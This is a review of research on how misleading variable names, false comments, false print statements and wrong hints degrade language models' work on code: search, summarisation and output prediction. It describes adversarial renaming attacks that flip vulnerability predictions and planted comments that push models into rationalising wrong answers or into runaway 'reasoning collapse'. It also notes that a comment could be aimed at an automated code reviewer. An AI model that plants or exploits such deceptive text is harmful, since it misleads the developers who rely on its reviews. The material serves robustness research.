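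The early results depend heavily on whether the models could adapt to the new names. Wang and colleagues also shuffled real names between programs, so that `bubble_sort` might become `aes_encryption`. In Java code search, shuffled names were hardly worse than random strings. Models scored 17.03 when all the names were shuffled and 17.42 when all were replaced with random strings. The models had trained on data with these same kinds of names, so they could have learned that the names were useless. The experiment therefore measures how much information is lost with the names, but gives little evidence of how strongly a false name misleads a model that expects names to be true.

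Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, replaced each identifier in the test programs with a random one from the same dataset, then tested models trained on ordinary code. When the task was to predict a function's name from its body, CodeBERT's score fell from 40.81 to 17.91, and the models' scores fell by an average of 55.4% in relative terms. The falls were smaller for finding defects (8.9%) and for sorting programs by the problem they solve (12.3%). In one example, a model called NCS correctly named a sorting function `sort`, but answered `open` after the researchers renamed the variable `arr` to `f`. Gao and colleagues think this happened because programmers often use `f` for a file in functions that open one.

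The size of the effect varied with the task in both experiments. When Wang and colleagues asked models to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, replacing every name with a random string lowered the score from 94.87 to 86.77, a much smaller drop than in code search. Unlike comparing two programs, code search requires connecting an ordinary sentence to a program, and names are the part of a program most like ordinary language.

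Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, searched for variable names that would change a model's answer. They generated natural-looking replacements, such as `queue` for `buffer`, and tried them until the answer changed or they ran out of options. When the task was predicting security flaws, the attack succeeded in 53.62% of attempts on CodeBERT and 76.95% on GraphCodeBERT. When the task was recognising equivalent code, it succeeded in 27.79% of attempts on CodeBERT and 7.96% on GraphCodeBERT. These rates measure how often an attacker can find a harmful name by searching, which will be higher than the rate at which an ordinary poor name does harm.

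*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compared five attacks and found that random replacement names were more effective than names chosen to fit the surrounding code.

### One false name when the code gives the answer

Names can legitimately help a model with matching, search and completion, but it shouldn't need them to identify a variable's type when the code makes the type clear. Shen and colleagues tested this with 317 variables from 217 Python projects, choosing ones whose type, such as integer, string or list, was clear from the nearby code. For example, a variable that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 in a loop is an integer whether its name is `count` or `username`. They removed type annotations, comments and docstrings that could reveal the type, and asked each model to choose one of 15 types.

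Only the name of the variable in question changed. One version replaced it with a placeholder, and another with a real name usually given to variables of a different type.

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. The only significant difference was between misleading and neutral names for GPT-4o-mini, which scored higher with the misleading names, contrary to the theory.

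This limits the main finding. Models do not follow every false name, and a single one has little consistent effect when the nearby code makes the answer plain. But in this task, unlike the others, the code settles the answer and all the names except one are accurate. Wang and colleagues' search results show how much the accuracy of the other names can matter. A version of the task in which every name was false would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

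The task was also easy, since most variables had simple types, which the models nearly always identified correctly. Their answers changed mostly on dictionaries, a more complex type that stores key-value pairs. The result may not hold when working out the answer from the code takes many steps.

### Newer models and longer programs

The four models that answered prompts in Face/Off's main tasks date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. In the directional test, borrowed names lowered the scores of the three stronger models by 20 to 25 points and that of GPT-3.5-turbo by 40, so the stronger models did better but were still clearly misled. These results don't establish how much a leading model of 2026 would lose. The small reasoning models that Le and colleagues tested also lost accuracy with misleading names, but on a different task, output prediction. Shen and colleagues reduced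 the losses, but did not remove them, with instructions about renaming and further training on renamed code.

More recently, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, tested code search with embedding models released up to 2025, on functions from real C and C++ projects, using neutral names and random ones. They instructed the models that wrote the search queries not to use identifier names. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks for Voyage-code-3, a specialised code model, and for a general-purpose OpenAI model.

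| Functions | Average length | Voyage-code-3, original to neutral names | OpenAI model, original to neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only standard library functions and types | 13 lines | 86.93 to 84.22 | 80.16 to 70.13 |
| Also use types defined in the project | 13 lines | 92.10 to 77.18 | 81.66 to 37.14 |
| Also call other functions in the project | 72 lines | 85.43 to 58.58 | 78.76 to 29.44 |

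Voyage-code-3, a newer specialised model, lost less than 3 points on short functions that stand alone, while Text-embedding-3 lost 19 in Face/Off. The programs and queries differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. On longer functions that depend on other code, Voyage-code-3 lost 27 points, even though its input included the functions that the longer ones call. Face/Off's short programs may therefore understate how much models depend on names in ordinary software.

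Some of that dependence is reasonable, because the name of a project's own type, such as `Invoice`, may be the only clue that a function using it deals with invoices. Wang, Huang and colleagues also did not test misleading names, so their results show how much worse newer search models do when names are uninformative, but not whether false names would make them retrieve the wrong program.

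## Experiments that compare summarising renamed code with predicting its output

Names are fair evidence when a model describes what a program is for, but they should not matter when it predicts the output of a program it can see in full. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave models both kinds of task to see whether names matter even where only the logic should. (Cuong Chi Le led this team. The Le who compared models with students is Jack Le.)

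The experiments used two sets of Python programs. ClassEval contains classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it, and uses descriptive names. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems, where names tend to be short, like `n` and `s`. The median variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all non-reasoning models released in 2024 or 2025.

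### Four kinds of renaming

| Names | What replaces the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Placeholders that keep only the identifier's role | `class1`, `method1`, `var1` |
| Look-alike | Strings that are hard to tell apart | Long runs of nearly identical characters |
| Other-field | Terms from an unrelated subject, such as medicine | `adrenaline_fd`, `glucagon_d6` |
| Misleading | Names that imply the wrong behaviour | `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers |

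These names can imply a particular wrong output, unlike the misleading names in the student experiment. For example, a function called `compute_max` that adds its inputs returns 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, but a reader who believed the name would answer 3.

### Summaries of classes and of contest solutions

One ClassEval program implements Minesweeper, with names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`. GPT-4o summarised the original code as a Minesweeper game and described how it starts, how it is played and when the player wins. After the researchers replaced the names, GPT-4o described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, and never mentioned the game.

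To measure this across many programs, the researchers had GPT-4o grade every summary from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether it captured the program's intent, and converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100. The table's scores for renamed code combine the different kinds of renaming.

| Model | ClassEval, whole classes | ClassEval, single methods | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 to 58.7 | 65.9 to 44.6 | 73.4 to 70.1 |
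| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 to 72.1 | 55.9 to 49.6 | 87.7 to 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 to 76.7 | 56.2 to 51.9 | 83.6 to 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 to 66.4 | 56.0 to 48.1 | 77.5 to 78.2 |

All four models scored about the same on the original classes, but GPT-4o lost 29 points after renaming and DeepSeek V3 lost 11. A test on ordinary code would have hidden that difference. On contest code, no model lost more than 6 points. (For Llama 4 Maverick's score on renamed contest code, the paper gives 78.2 in its table and 80.2 in its text.)

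Le, Pham and colleagues attribute the stability on contest code to its structure, which often follows a standard algorithm that a model can recognise without names. For example, the models correctly summarised a function that turns a string into a palindrome, with or without its original variable names. However, the function is called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, which describes its task. The median name length of two characters covers only variables, so it leaves out clues like this one.

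The losses on ClassEval don't show that the models misread the code, because the grading rewards a summary for stating the program's purpose, and an accurate description of grid updates can leave that out. The grader was also one of the models under test. Its grades avoid the worst problem of ROUGE-L, since a summary doesn't have to repeat the reference's words, but they still depend on one model's judgment.

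### Descriptions of renamed Java programs

Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *The Code Barrier*, found a similar loss in a larger group of models. They removed the comments from 250 Java programs that solve contest-style problems. In one version they replaced the names with uninformative ones, in another they added code that had no effect, and in a third they encoded the numbers and strings so that the program had to decode them as it ran. Across 13 models, the share of accurate descriptions fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points after renaming, 6.2 after adding the useless code and 21.4 after the encoding. GPT-4o lost 7.3 points from renaming, and some models lost more than 30.

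For the altered programs, each model first rewrote the code in a readable form, and GPT-4o then described the result. For the ordinary programs, each model wrote its own description. The 18.6 points therefore mix the effect of the names with each model's skill at rewriting and GPT-4o's skill at describing.

Nikiema and colleagues also compiled and ran the rewritten programs. For renamed programs, the best models' rewrites passed the tests in up to 90% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that models can undo a renaming when asked, but a model that copied the renamed program unchanged would also pass, because the program already works. By a stricter measure, which compared descriptions of the rewritten and original programs, the average success rate was 22.7%.

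The same team tested whether true comments help models describe code. On 101 programs with English comments, 8 of the 13 models were more accurate with the comments than without them, and GPT-4o's accuracy was about 87% with them and 84% without. The researchers found no statistically significant difference and suggest that the comments were too short to help much.

Nikiema and colleagues did not ask the models to predict outputs, so their results do not show whether names affect a task that can be solved from the code's logic alone.

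### Output prediction under each kind of renaming

In a first experiment, Le, Pham and colleagues compared a model's output predictions for original and renamed programs, but they don't name the model. The share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. With three attempts allowed, it fell from 89.2% to 83.3% and from 97.9% to 80.1%, respectively. Both drops were larger on LiveCodeBench's contest code, where renaming had barely affected the summaries.

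They then separated the kinds of renaming. To avoid trivial programs, they kept only those with many paths through the code, which left 37 ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench solutions. They ran each program five times. The table shows the average percentage of correct first answers. The rows for all four models are simple averages of the rows above them.

| Programs and model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Other-field | Misleading |
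|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| All four | 85.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
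| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| All four | 90.4 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Overall, models were no less accurate with misleading names than with neutral ones. On ClassEval, average accuracy was nearly equal for the two, with two models slightly better under misleading names and two slightly worse. On LiveCodeBench, misleading names reduced accuracy less on average than any other kind of renaming, and GPT-4o's accuracy with them was almost the same as with the original names.

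The small samples leave most of the individual gaps uncertain. One program out of 37 accounts for 2.7 points, about the size of the differences between neutral and misleading names on ClassEval. Running each program five times averages out variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't make the programs more representative, and the paper gives no margins of error. On contest code, all four models did worst with look-alike names, which is the clearest result.

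Le, Pham and colleagues report in their abstract that renaming consistently reduces accuracy in output prediction, but they conclude that accuracy stays largely the same unless the names play a part in the program's behaviour. The results in their table fall somewhere between these two descriptions. Renaming lowered accuracy in every case except Llama 4 Maverick with neutral names on ClassEval, but the drop reached 10 points in only one case on ClassEval, compared with six on LiveCodeBench.

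The result also differs from what Le and colleagues found with much smaller models on the students' very short programs, where misleading names hurt the two best models far more than neutral names did. Le, Pham and colleagues used names like `compute_max`, so they could have counted how often a model returned the maximum instead of the sum, but they report only how often the answer was right.

### Names as cues for memorised programs

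Renaming lowers a model's accuracy at predicting a program's output, which is puzzling if the model can trace the program. Le, Pham and colleagues show GPT-4o tracing one program step by step, first with its original names and then with look-alike names, and reaching the correct result, 7.0, both times. Their explanation is that models do not always trace. Contest problems and their solutions circulate widely, and a model may have seen a program in training together with its test cases. A familiar name would then cue the model to recall the stored answer, and renaming would remove that cue.

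To test this, they had GPT-4o write a new input that changed each program's correct output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a wrong answer could easily match the published output by chance. Suppose a program's published test gives 12 and the new input should give 15. A model that recalls the published test will answer 12, while one that traces the code badly could answer almost anything.

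On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs and Llama 4 Maverick for 9. Renaming made such answers less common. The table shows the counts beside each model's accuracy on the original inputs.

| Model and names | Answers that matched the old output | Accuracy on the original inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original | 13 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o, look-alike | 5 | 68.7% |
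| GPT-4o, misleading | 2 | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, original | 9 | 80.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, look-alike | 5 | 56.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, misleading | 3 | 75.5% |

The counts support the idea that names can trigger recall. A mistake in tracing the code might also produce the old answer if the new input were similar to the old one, but such mistakes should not become rarer when the names are harder to read. The paper does not report how many programs remained after the filter, so the counts cannot be converted to rates.

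Recall does not explain most of the lost accuracy. If renaming lowered accuracy by blocking recall, misleading names should have lowered it the most, because models gave the old output least often with them. But misleading names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 1 point. Look-alike names lowered it by 14 points, even though GPT-4o gave the old output more often with them. The pattern was the same for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V3 gave the old output for only two ClassEval programs and no LiveCodeBench ones, yet it lost 21 points on ClassEval with look-alike names.

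#### Names that are hard to keep apart

For the look-alike names, a simpler explanation fits better: the variables are hard to tell apart. To predict an output, a reader has to remember which value belongs to which variable, and even a person would make mistakes when long names differ by only a character or two. An unfamiliar name also usually splits into several tokens, so a model has more to copy correctly each time it mentions the variable.

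*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* illustrates how much rare characters can increase a program's token count. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ordinary operators and keywords of a small programming language with characters from a rare script. The median length of their longest programs rose from 9,183 tokens to 19,016, although the programs behaved the same.

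Name length can't fully explain the results either, because misleading names did the least damage in contest code even though they are longer than its one-letter names. This may be because they are ordinary words that are easy to tell apart.

Le and colleagues found a related pattern in small models on a separate set of 50 programs with misleading names. They measured how far the new names were from the originals in meaning, and how much of a model's uncertainty fell on identifiers as it wrote its answer. Distant names alone did not lower accuracy, which was 33.1% in the fifth of answers with the most distant names and 31.7% where both measures were low. Accuracy dropped to 21.3% in the 80 answers where both measures were high. This is a small group and the pattern is a correlation, but it suggests that a false meaning does most harm when a model also has trouble tracking the names.

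#### ClassEval-Obf

Le, Pham and colleagues responded to the recall problem by releasing ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with names replaced in the four ways. They take the small gaps between original and renamed code on the complex programs, mostly 3 to 7%, as evidence that the new benchmark measures reasoning more reliably. But a small gap shows only that a model lost little from the renaming, and the look-alike version partly tests how well a model handles confusing strings.

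Renaming does not stop a model from learning the published benchmark in later training, because the researchers' tools always produce the same new names. The researchers also recommend using new inputs with new correct outputs, which tests recall more directly.

### Swapped built-in functions

An earlier experiment tested the opposite case, in which the names stay familiar and their meanings change. Python comes with built-in functions such as `len`, which counts the items in something, and `print`, which displays a value. A program can reassign these names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, gave models the opening of a function after a line that exchanged two of them:

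```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

This function would usually end with `print(len(x))`. After the swap, `len` displays and `print` counts, so the correct line is `len(print(x))`. The usual line would display `x` itself and then stop with an error.

Renaming leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so a prediction of its output should not change either. A swap statement changes what two names refer to, so the code that follows has to change too. Miceli-Barone and colleagues express this difference with two equations, in which `T` applies a change `g` to an input `x` and `S` applies the corresponding change to the result.

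- Invariance: `f(T(g, x)) = f(x)`. If `f` gives a program's behaviour and `g` is a renaming, the behaviour is the same before and after.
- Equivariance: `f(T(g, x)) = S(g, f(x))`. If `f` gives the right way to finish a function and `g` is a swap, the right ending changes in step, with the two names exchanged.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from 559 public Python repositories, choosing functions that had a docstring and used at least two built-in functions. For each one, they made an ending that followed the swap and an ending that ignored it, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two. Every model, including versions of GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, always assigned a higher probability to the ending that ignored the swap.

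Larger models often preferred the wrong answer more strongly. In the first generation of GPT-3, the error grew with each increase in size, from 0.35 billion to 175 billion parameters. OPT and a later GPT-3 family showed a similar but less regular trend. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had trained on more code, hardly changed with size. OpenAI's Codex models improved with size, although the researchers tested only two. The paper's title therefore fits models trained mainly on ordinary text better than code models.

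Probability is an awkward measure here because real files almost never begin by swapping `len` and `print`, so a model that predicts common text has good reason to expect the usual code. In a second test, the researchers showed chat models both complete programs and asked which was more likely to be correct, allowing only a number as the answer. Guessing would score 50%, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored below 4%, and two Claude models from Anthropic scored 10 to 18%, with the larger one doing better. Scores this far below chance mean that the models were following the usual meanings of the names, because those meanings always implied the wrong program.

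A model that could explain the swap did not always apply it. In a conversation with the researchers, GPT-4 wrote `print(len(x))` and then correctly explained what the first line did. When they asked whether its answer was right, GPT-4 changed it to `len(x)`, and it gave the correct answer, `len(print(x))`, only after they questioned that too.

#### Later evidence on model size

The swap was one of several tasks from that period on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes another, in which a model must redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit. Over half of the model families, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, scored at or below chance at their largest size.

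That trend did not always continue. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when researchers tried such tasks on still larger models, performance on some of the tasks fell with model size and then rose again. The researchers suggested that the larger models had learned to ignore the distracting part of the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that reasoning models did little worse on the older tasks when they reasoned for longer. That test varied the length of reasoning, not model size, and neither result comes from the built-in swap.

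The later work most similar to the swap is by Thimmaiah and colleagues, who gave 11 leading models a program and the formal rules of a small language based on C, then asked for the final values of the program's variables. In one version, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". The variable names in the human-written programs were random strings, so they gave no clues. The best accuracy was about 90% under the standard rules, but it fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points as the researchers changed the meanings and made the programs more complex.

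So models newer than those of 2023 still have difficulty with familiar symbols that have new meanings. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models are worse at this, because it compares different models rather than sizes of the same one, and part of the drop in accuracy comes from the harder programs. The results on renaming and output prediction also include no models released after 2025, so it is unknown how much accuracy the leading models of 2026 would lose.

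## Experiments with false comments and false hints

A false comment can misstate what a program does more explicitly than a misleading name can, and it can even give a wrong answer to the question a model has to solve. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models on output prediction after adding false text to programs or disturbing their structure. Across 1,279 questions, accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% with direct answering and 13.8% with step-by-step prompting. These are relative declines, so a 23.2% fall would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 46%.

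The detailed figures below come from *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper that gives results for each model and each kind of change. Its overall averages are within 0.2 points of the published ones.

### How the researchers altered the programs

CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions written by a language model and all named `f`, supplies 800 of the questions. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems. Those functions have more complex code and meaningful names, such as `minimumCost`.

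Lam and colleagues first converted each program to its syntax tree and back to text, which removes the comments and standardises the layout. The baseline therefore has no comments, so the experiment does not compare false comments with true ones. After each change, they ran the program on the question's input to confirm that it still worked correctly.

An invented function shows the changes. It counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a text, so for `"banana"` it returns 3.

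```python
def count_a(text):
    count = 0
    for ch in text:
        if ch == "a":
            count += 1
    return count
```

| Change | What the altered program might contain | Answer for `"banana"` if the reader believes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | `def f(Var_1):`, with `Var_2` and `Var_3` for the other variables | None implied |
| False comment | `if ch == "a":  # This branch never runs.` | 0 |
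| False print statement | `print("The branch below never runs.")` just before the `if` | 0 |
| False hint | `return count  # For "banana", this returns 2.` | 2 |

The print statement outputs a line for every letter, but the function still returns 3, and the question is only about the return value.

GPT-4o wrote the false comments, and the researchers hand-picked those that were generic and plainly contradicted the code. They kept 20 for each kind of statement, such as loops, conditions and returns, and five for each common operation on data, such as sorting a list. For variables, their prompt asked for comments implying that the variable was useless or had no effect on the output. The print statements had similar messages. The hints were specific to each program and harder to dismiss. GPT-4o wrote them to be plausible but wrong, and the researchers checked that they were wrong before placing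 them at the function's definition or a return statement.

A separate version of each program changed the structure without adding any false statements. It had neutral names, conditions rewritten in roundabout ways, and useless code such as loops that never start.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The table shows the relative drop in accuracy for six of the models and the average drop across all 17. The number before each slash is for direct answering, and the number after it is for step-by-step prompting.

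| Model | False comments | False print statements | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.3% / 5.0% | 19.7% / 5.6% | 13.5% / 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.7% / 5.3% | 9.4% / 6.4% | 25.5% / 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.3% / 6.3% | 39.6% / 14.3% | 12.5% / 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.9% / 17.7% | 19.1% / 18.8% | 17.8% / 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.2% / 10.3% | 14.1% / 15.6% | 13.0% / 7.5% |
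| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.4% / 35.3% | 33.1% / 43.4% | 14.3% / 10.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 24.1% / 14.9% | 23.6% / 19.6% | 19.7% / 6.2% |

The paper's main averages also include the structural version, which lowered accuracy by 24.6% with direct answering and 14.6% with step-by-step prompting. The three kinds of false text alone lowered it by about 22% and 14% on average, so including the structural version changes the averages little.

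Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the added text itself, since comments make a program longer and harder to follow even when they are not false. The experiment did not measure this effect by testing true or irrelevant comments. When the models answered directly, useless code, which makes no false claims about the program, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for false comments. Shen and colleagues found that one useless line greatly hurt GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on a different task.

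Clutter is a poor explanation for the hints' effect, though, so their content must have mattered. A hint adds very little text, yet hints lowered scores on the LiveCodeBench questions by an average of 17.8 points, more than the 16.0 points lost to comments scattered through the code.

#### Differences between models

Within a family, larger models usually lost less accuracy to false comments. With direct answering, false comments lowered accuracy by 51% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B, and by 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Llama 3.1 405B. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had found the opposite for several families when they swapped the meanings of built-in functions. The Gemini models were an exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash on clean code but lost more accuracy to false comments.

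Models that resisted false comments did not always resist false hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models least affected by false comments, but it lost 32 points with false hints on LiveCodeBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 points with comments and 13 with hints. A single robustness score would hide this difference, because an obviously false comment tests whether a model can ignore nonsense, while a plausible hint tests whether it checks a claim that could be true.

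Step-by-step prompting helped most models, with some exceptions. False print statements lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 33% with direct answering and by 43% with step-by-step prompting. Step-by-step prompting had raised the model's accuracy on clean code from 48% to 71%, which left more room for a drop.

### Comments compared with print statements

A model could in principle learn that comments never affect a program and ignore everything after a hash character. It could not ignore print statements in the same way, because they are executable code. Lam and colleagues put similar messages in both forms to check whether models respond to the words or to the format.

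With direct answering, misleading comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 points and misleading print statements by 13.3, though 14 of the 17 models did worse with the same form on both sets of programs. With step-by-step prompting, print statements lowered accuracy by 19.6% and comments by 14.9%. Lam and colleagues attribute this difference to models working through a program line by line, including the print statements because they run, and then treating the printed message as a fact about the program.

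Accuracy also fell as false comments became denser, and it fell faster for smaller models. The researchers tested models from Alibaba's Qwen series on CRUXEval programs, varying the probability of adding a comment at each possible place from 0 to 1. When Qwen2.5-72B was prompted to reason step by step, its average output fell slightly as the comments increased, from 295 tokens to 275. The researchers think it sometimes reached a conclusion early without analysing the code fully. The output of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model also from Alibaba, grew from 1,391 tokens to 1,814.

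False comments seem to affect models' direct answers even when the prompt tells the models to ignore them. GPT-4o scored 45.7% on the LiveCodeBench programs with false comments, and 45.9% when the prompt told it to ignore the comments.

### Renaming with and without meaningful names to lose

The two sets of programs also allow a comparison, missing from most renaming experiments, between functions with uninformative and descriptive names. Neutral names should do little harm on CRUXEval, where functions are already called `f`, and more on LiveCodeBench, where they replace names like `minimumCost`. With direct answering, the average loss was 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench.

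| Model | Points lost on CRUXEval | Points lost on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 1.4 |

This agrees with the evidence from code search and summaries that function names carry the most information. But the two sets differ in more than their names. LiveCodeBench programs are more complex, and their function names may lead models to recall memorised answers, an effect Le, Pham and colleagues suspected.

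DeepSeek-V3 lost less than 1 point when Le, Pham and colleagues gave LiveCodeBench programs neutral names. The difference may come from how hard each test was, since a model that can already trace a program has little need for its names. DeepSeek-V3 got 99.3% of their original programs right, but only 67.8% of the LiveCodeBench questions here, where it had to answer immediately.

The tests with useless code give further evidence that names help models follow a program. Adding useless code lowered scores by 8.0 points on CRUXEval but only 3.9 on LiveCodeBench, although LiveCodeBench programs are harder. Lam and colleagues think this is because the meaningful names still helped models tell the real program from the added code. When the researchers also replaced the names and rewrote the conditions, scores fell more on LiveCodeBench (15.5 points) than on CRUXEval (13.2).

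Neutral names alone lowered scores by an average of 4.6 points over the two sets, and false comments alone lowered them by about three times as much. On LiveCodeBench, false comments lowered scores by an average of 16 points, even though models could check the comments against the programs' logic and accurate names.

### How models justify a false hint

In conference slides for the final version, Lam, Wang and colleagues use a response from Qwen2.5-72B to describe two ways step-by-step answers go wrong. In distraction, false text diverts the model from its trace of the program. In rationalisation, the model accepts a false hint and adjusts its reasoning to fit.

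Suppose the hint gives 2 as the result of `count_a` for `"banana"`. A model might correctly count the first two "a"s, notice that its count matches the hint, and then wrongly argue that the loop stops before the last letter, so the function returns 2. The answer looks like a trace of the code, but the model stopped counting there because of the hint. Someone who read only the explanation could easily miss the mistake, since most of the steps are right.

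Examples like the Qwen response show that rationalisation happens, but not how often. The accuracy scores don't show this either, because every wrong answer scores zero, whether or not it matches the hint. Counting the wrong answers that match the hint would be a directional test like the one Shen and colleagues used for borrowed names.

As with names, trusting a hint can be reasonable for a model that cannot trace the program. The researchers limited direct answers to 200 tokens, which left no room to work through a long program. Two results fit this account. Hints lowered scores by 7.1 points on the simpler CRUXEval programs and by 17.8 on LiveCodeBench. Step-by-step prompting reduced the average relative loss from 19.7% to 6.2%, a larger improvement than for comments or print statements.

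#### False instructions from the user

A user can also mislead a model directly. Vaughan's (2026) blog post *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* describes a July 2026 preprint in which Jaiswal and colleagues gave code models 538 algorithmic Python problems, each once with a correct diagnostic instruction and once with a deliberately wrong one. The researchers recorded whether the resulting code passed. According to Vaughan, the models tended to follow the wrong instructions.

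Following a false instruction is a different kind of failure from believing a false comment. An instruction comes from the person the model is working for, who may know something that isn't in the code, whereas a comment may come from anyone who has edited the file. The distinction is less clear when somebody writes a comment for an automated code reviewer to read.

### Reasoning models

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini (at low and high effort), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The table shows the models' results on the LiveCodeBench questions, with changes in percentage points. The last column gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

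| Model | Accuracy on clean code | With false comments | With false print statements | With false hints | Tokens, clean code to false hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 98.96% | −12.32 | −3.55 | −19.62 | 240 to 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.00% | −5.64 | −0.63 | −28.39 | 1,084 to 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.79% | −2.71 | −0.42 | −0.63 | 906 to 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 98.96% | −4.59 | −1.88 | −1.04 | 1,518 to 3,713 |

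These models got nearly every clean program right, and none lost more than 2 points from the structural changes on either set of programs. They also handled print statements better than comments, unlike the other models under step-by-step prompting. The researchers take this as a sign that the models still tend to treat comments as authoritative.

False hints affected the reasoning models very differently. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about 1 point or less, while o3-mini lost 20 points at low effort and 28 at high effort. At high effort, o3-mini had answered every one of these questions correctly without the hints, so its errors are hard to excuse as sensible reliance on hints about code it could not trace. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did better on the same questions with step-by-step prompting, scoring 94.4% on clean code and 94.8% with false hints.

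Higher reasoning effort made o3-mini more vulnerable to false hints but less vulnerable to ordinary false comments. The paper suggests that longer reasoning can amplify the confusion that a contradiction causes. The researchers also capped o3-mini at 20,000 tokens, which may explain some of the 28-point loss, because at least one answer reached the cap and might have stopped before giving a result. But the answers averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% could have reached the cap, and it cannot explain the whole loss.

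Each reasoning model answered each question only once, so small differences are uncertain. The other 17 models date from 2024, and the reasoning models from early 2025. The size of the effect on the leading models of 2026 is still unknown, and the contrast between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 suggests that a model's accuracy on clean code may not predict it.

#### When QwQ-32B could not settle a contradiction

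On 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, a false hint led QwQ-32B to write more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with an average of about 1,500 on clean code. Lam and colleagues call this failure reasoning collapse.

In the case described in most detail, the correct answer was −1 and the hint gave 12. The model worked out −1 early on, then noticed the 12, rechecked its reasoning, found no error, and tried again. After repeated checks, it began listing possibilities one by one, and then inventing explanations of how the program might produce 12. It ended up repeating "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

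The researchers counted words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "hmm", in QwQ-32B's reasoning. The running total grew roughly with the square of the reasoning's length, so these words became more frequent as the model continued. They attribute this to the model trying to justify the hint while staying faithful to its own trace of the code, which were incompatible goals.

The collapse occurred on under 1% of the questions, and QwQ-32B's accuracy with hints fell by only 1 point. The model usually rejected the hint but generated more than twice as many tokens. Those extra tokens cost money for whoever runs the model, and someone who can edit a file's comments could cause this on purpose. The o3-mini errors were far more common and would be harder to notice, because they look like ordinary answers.

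### Why input prediction can reward false comments

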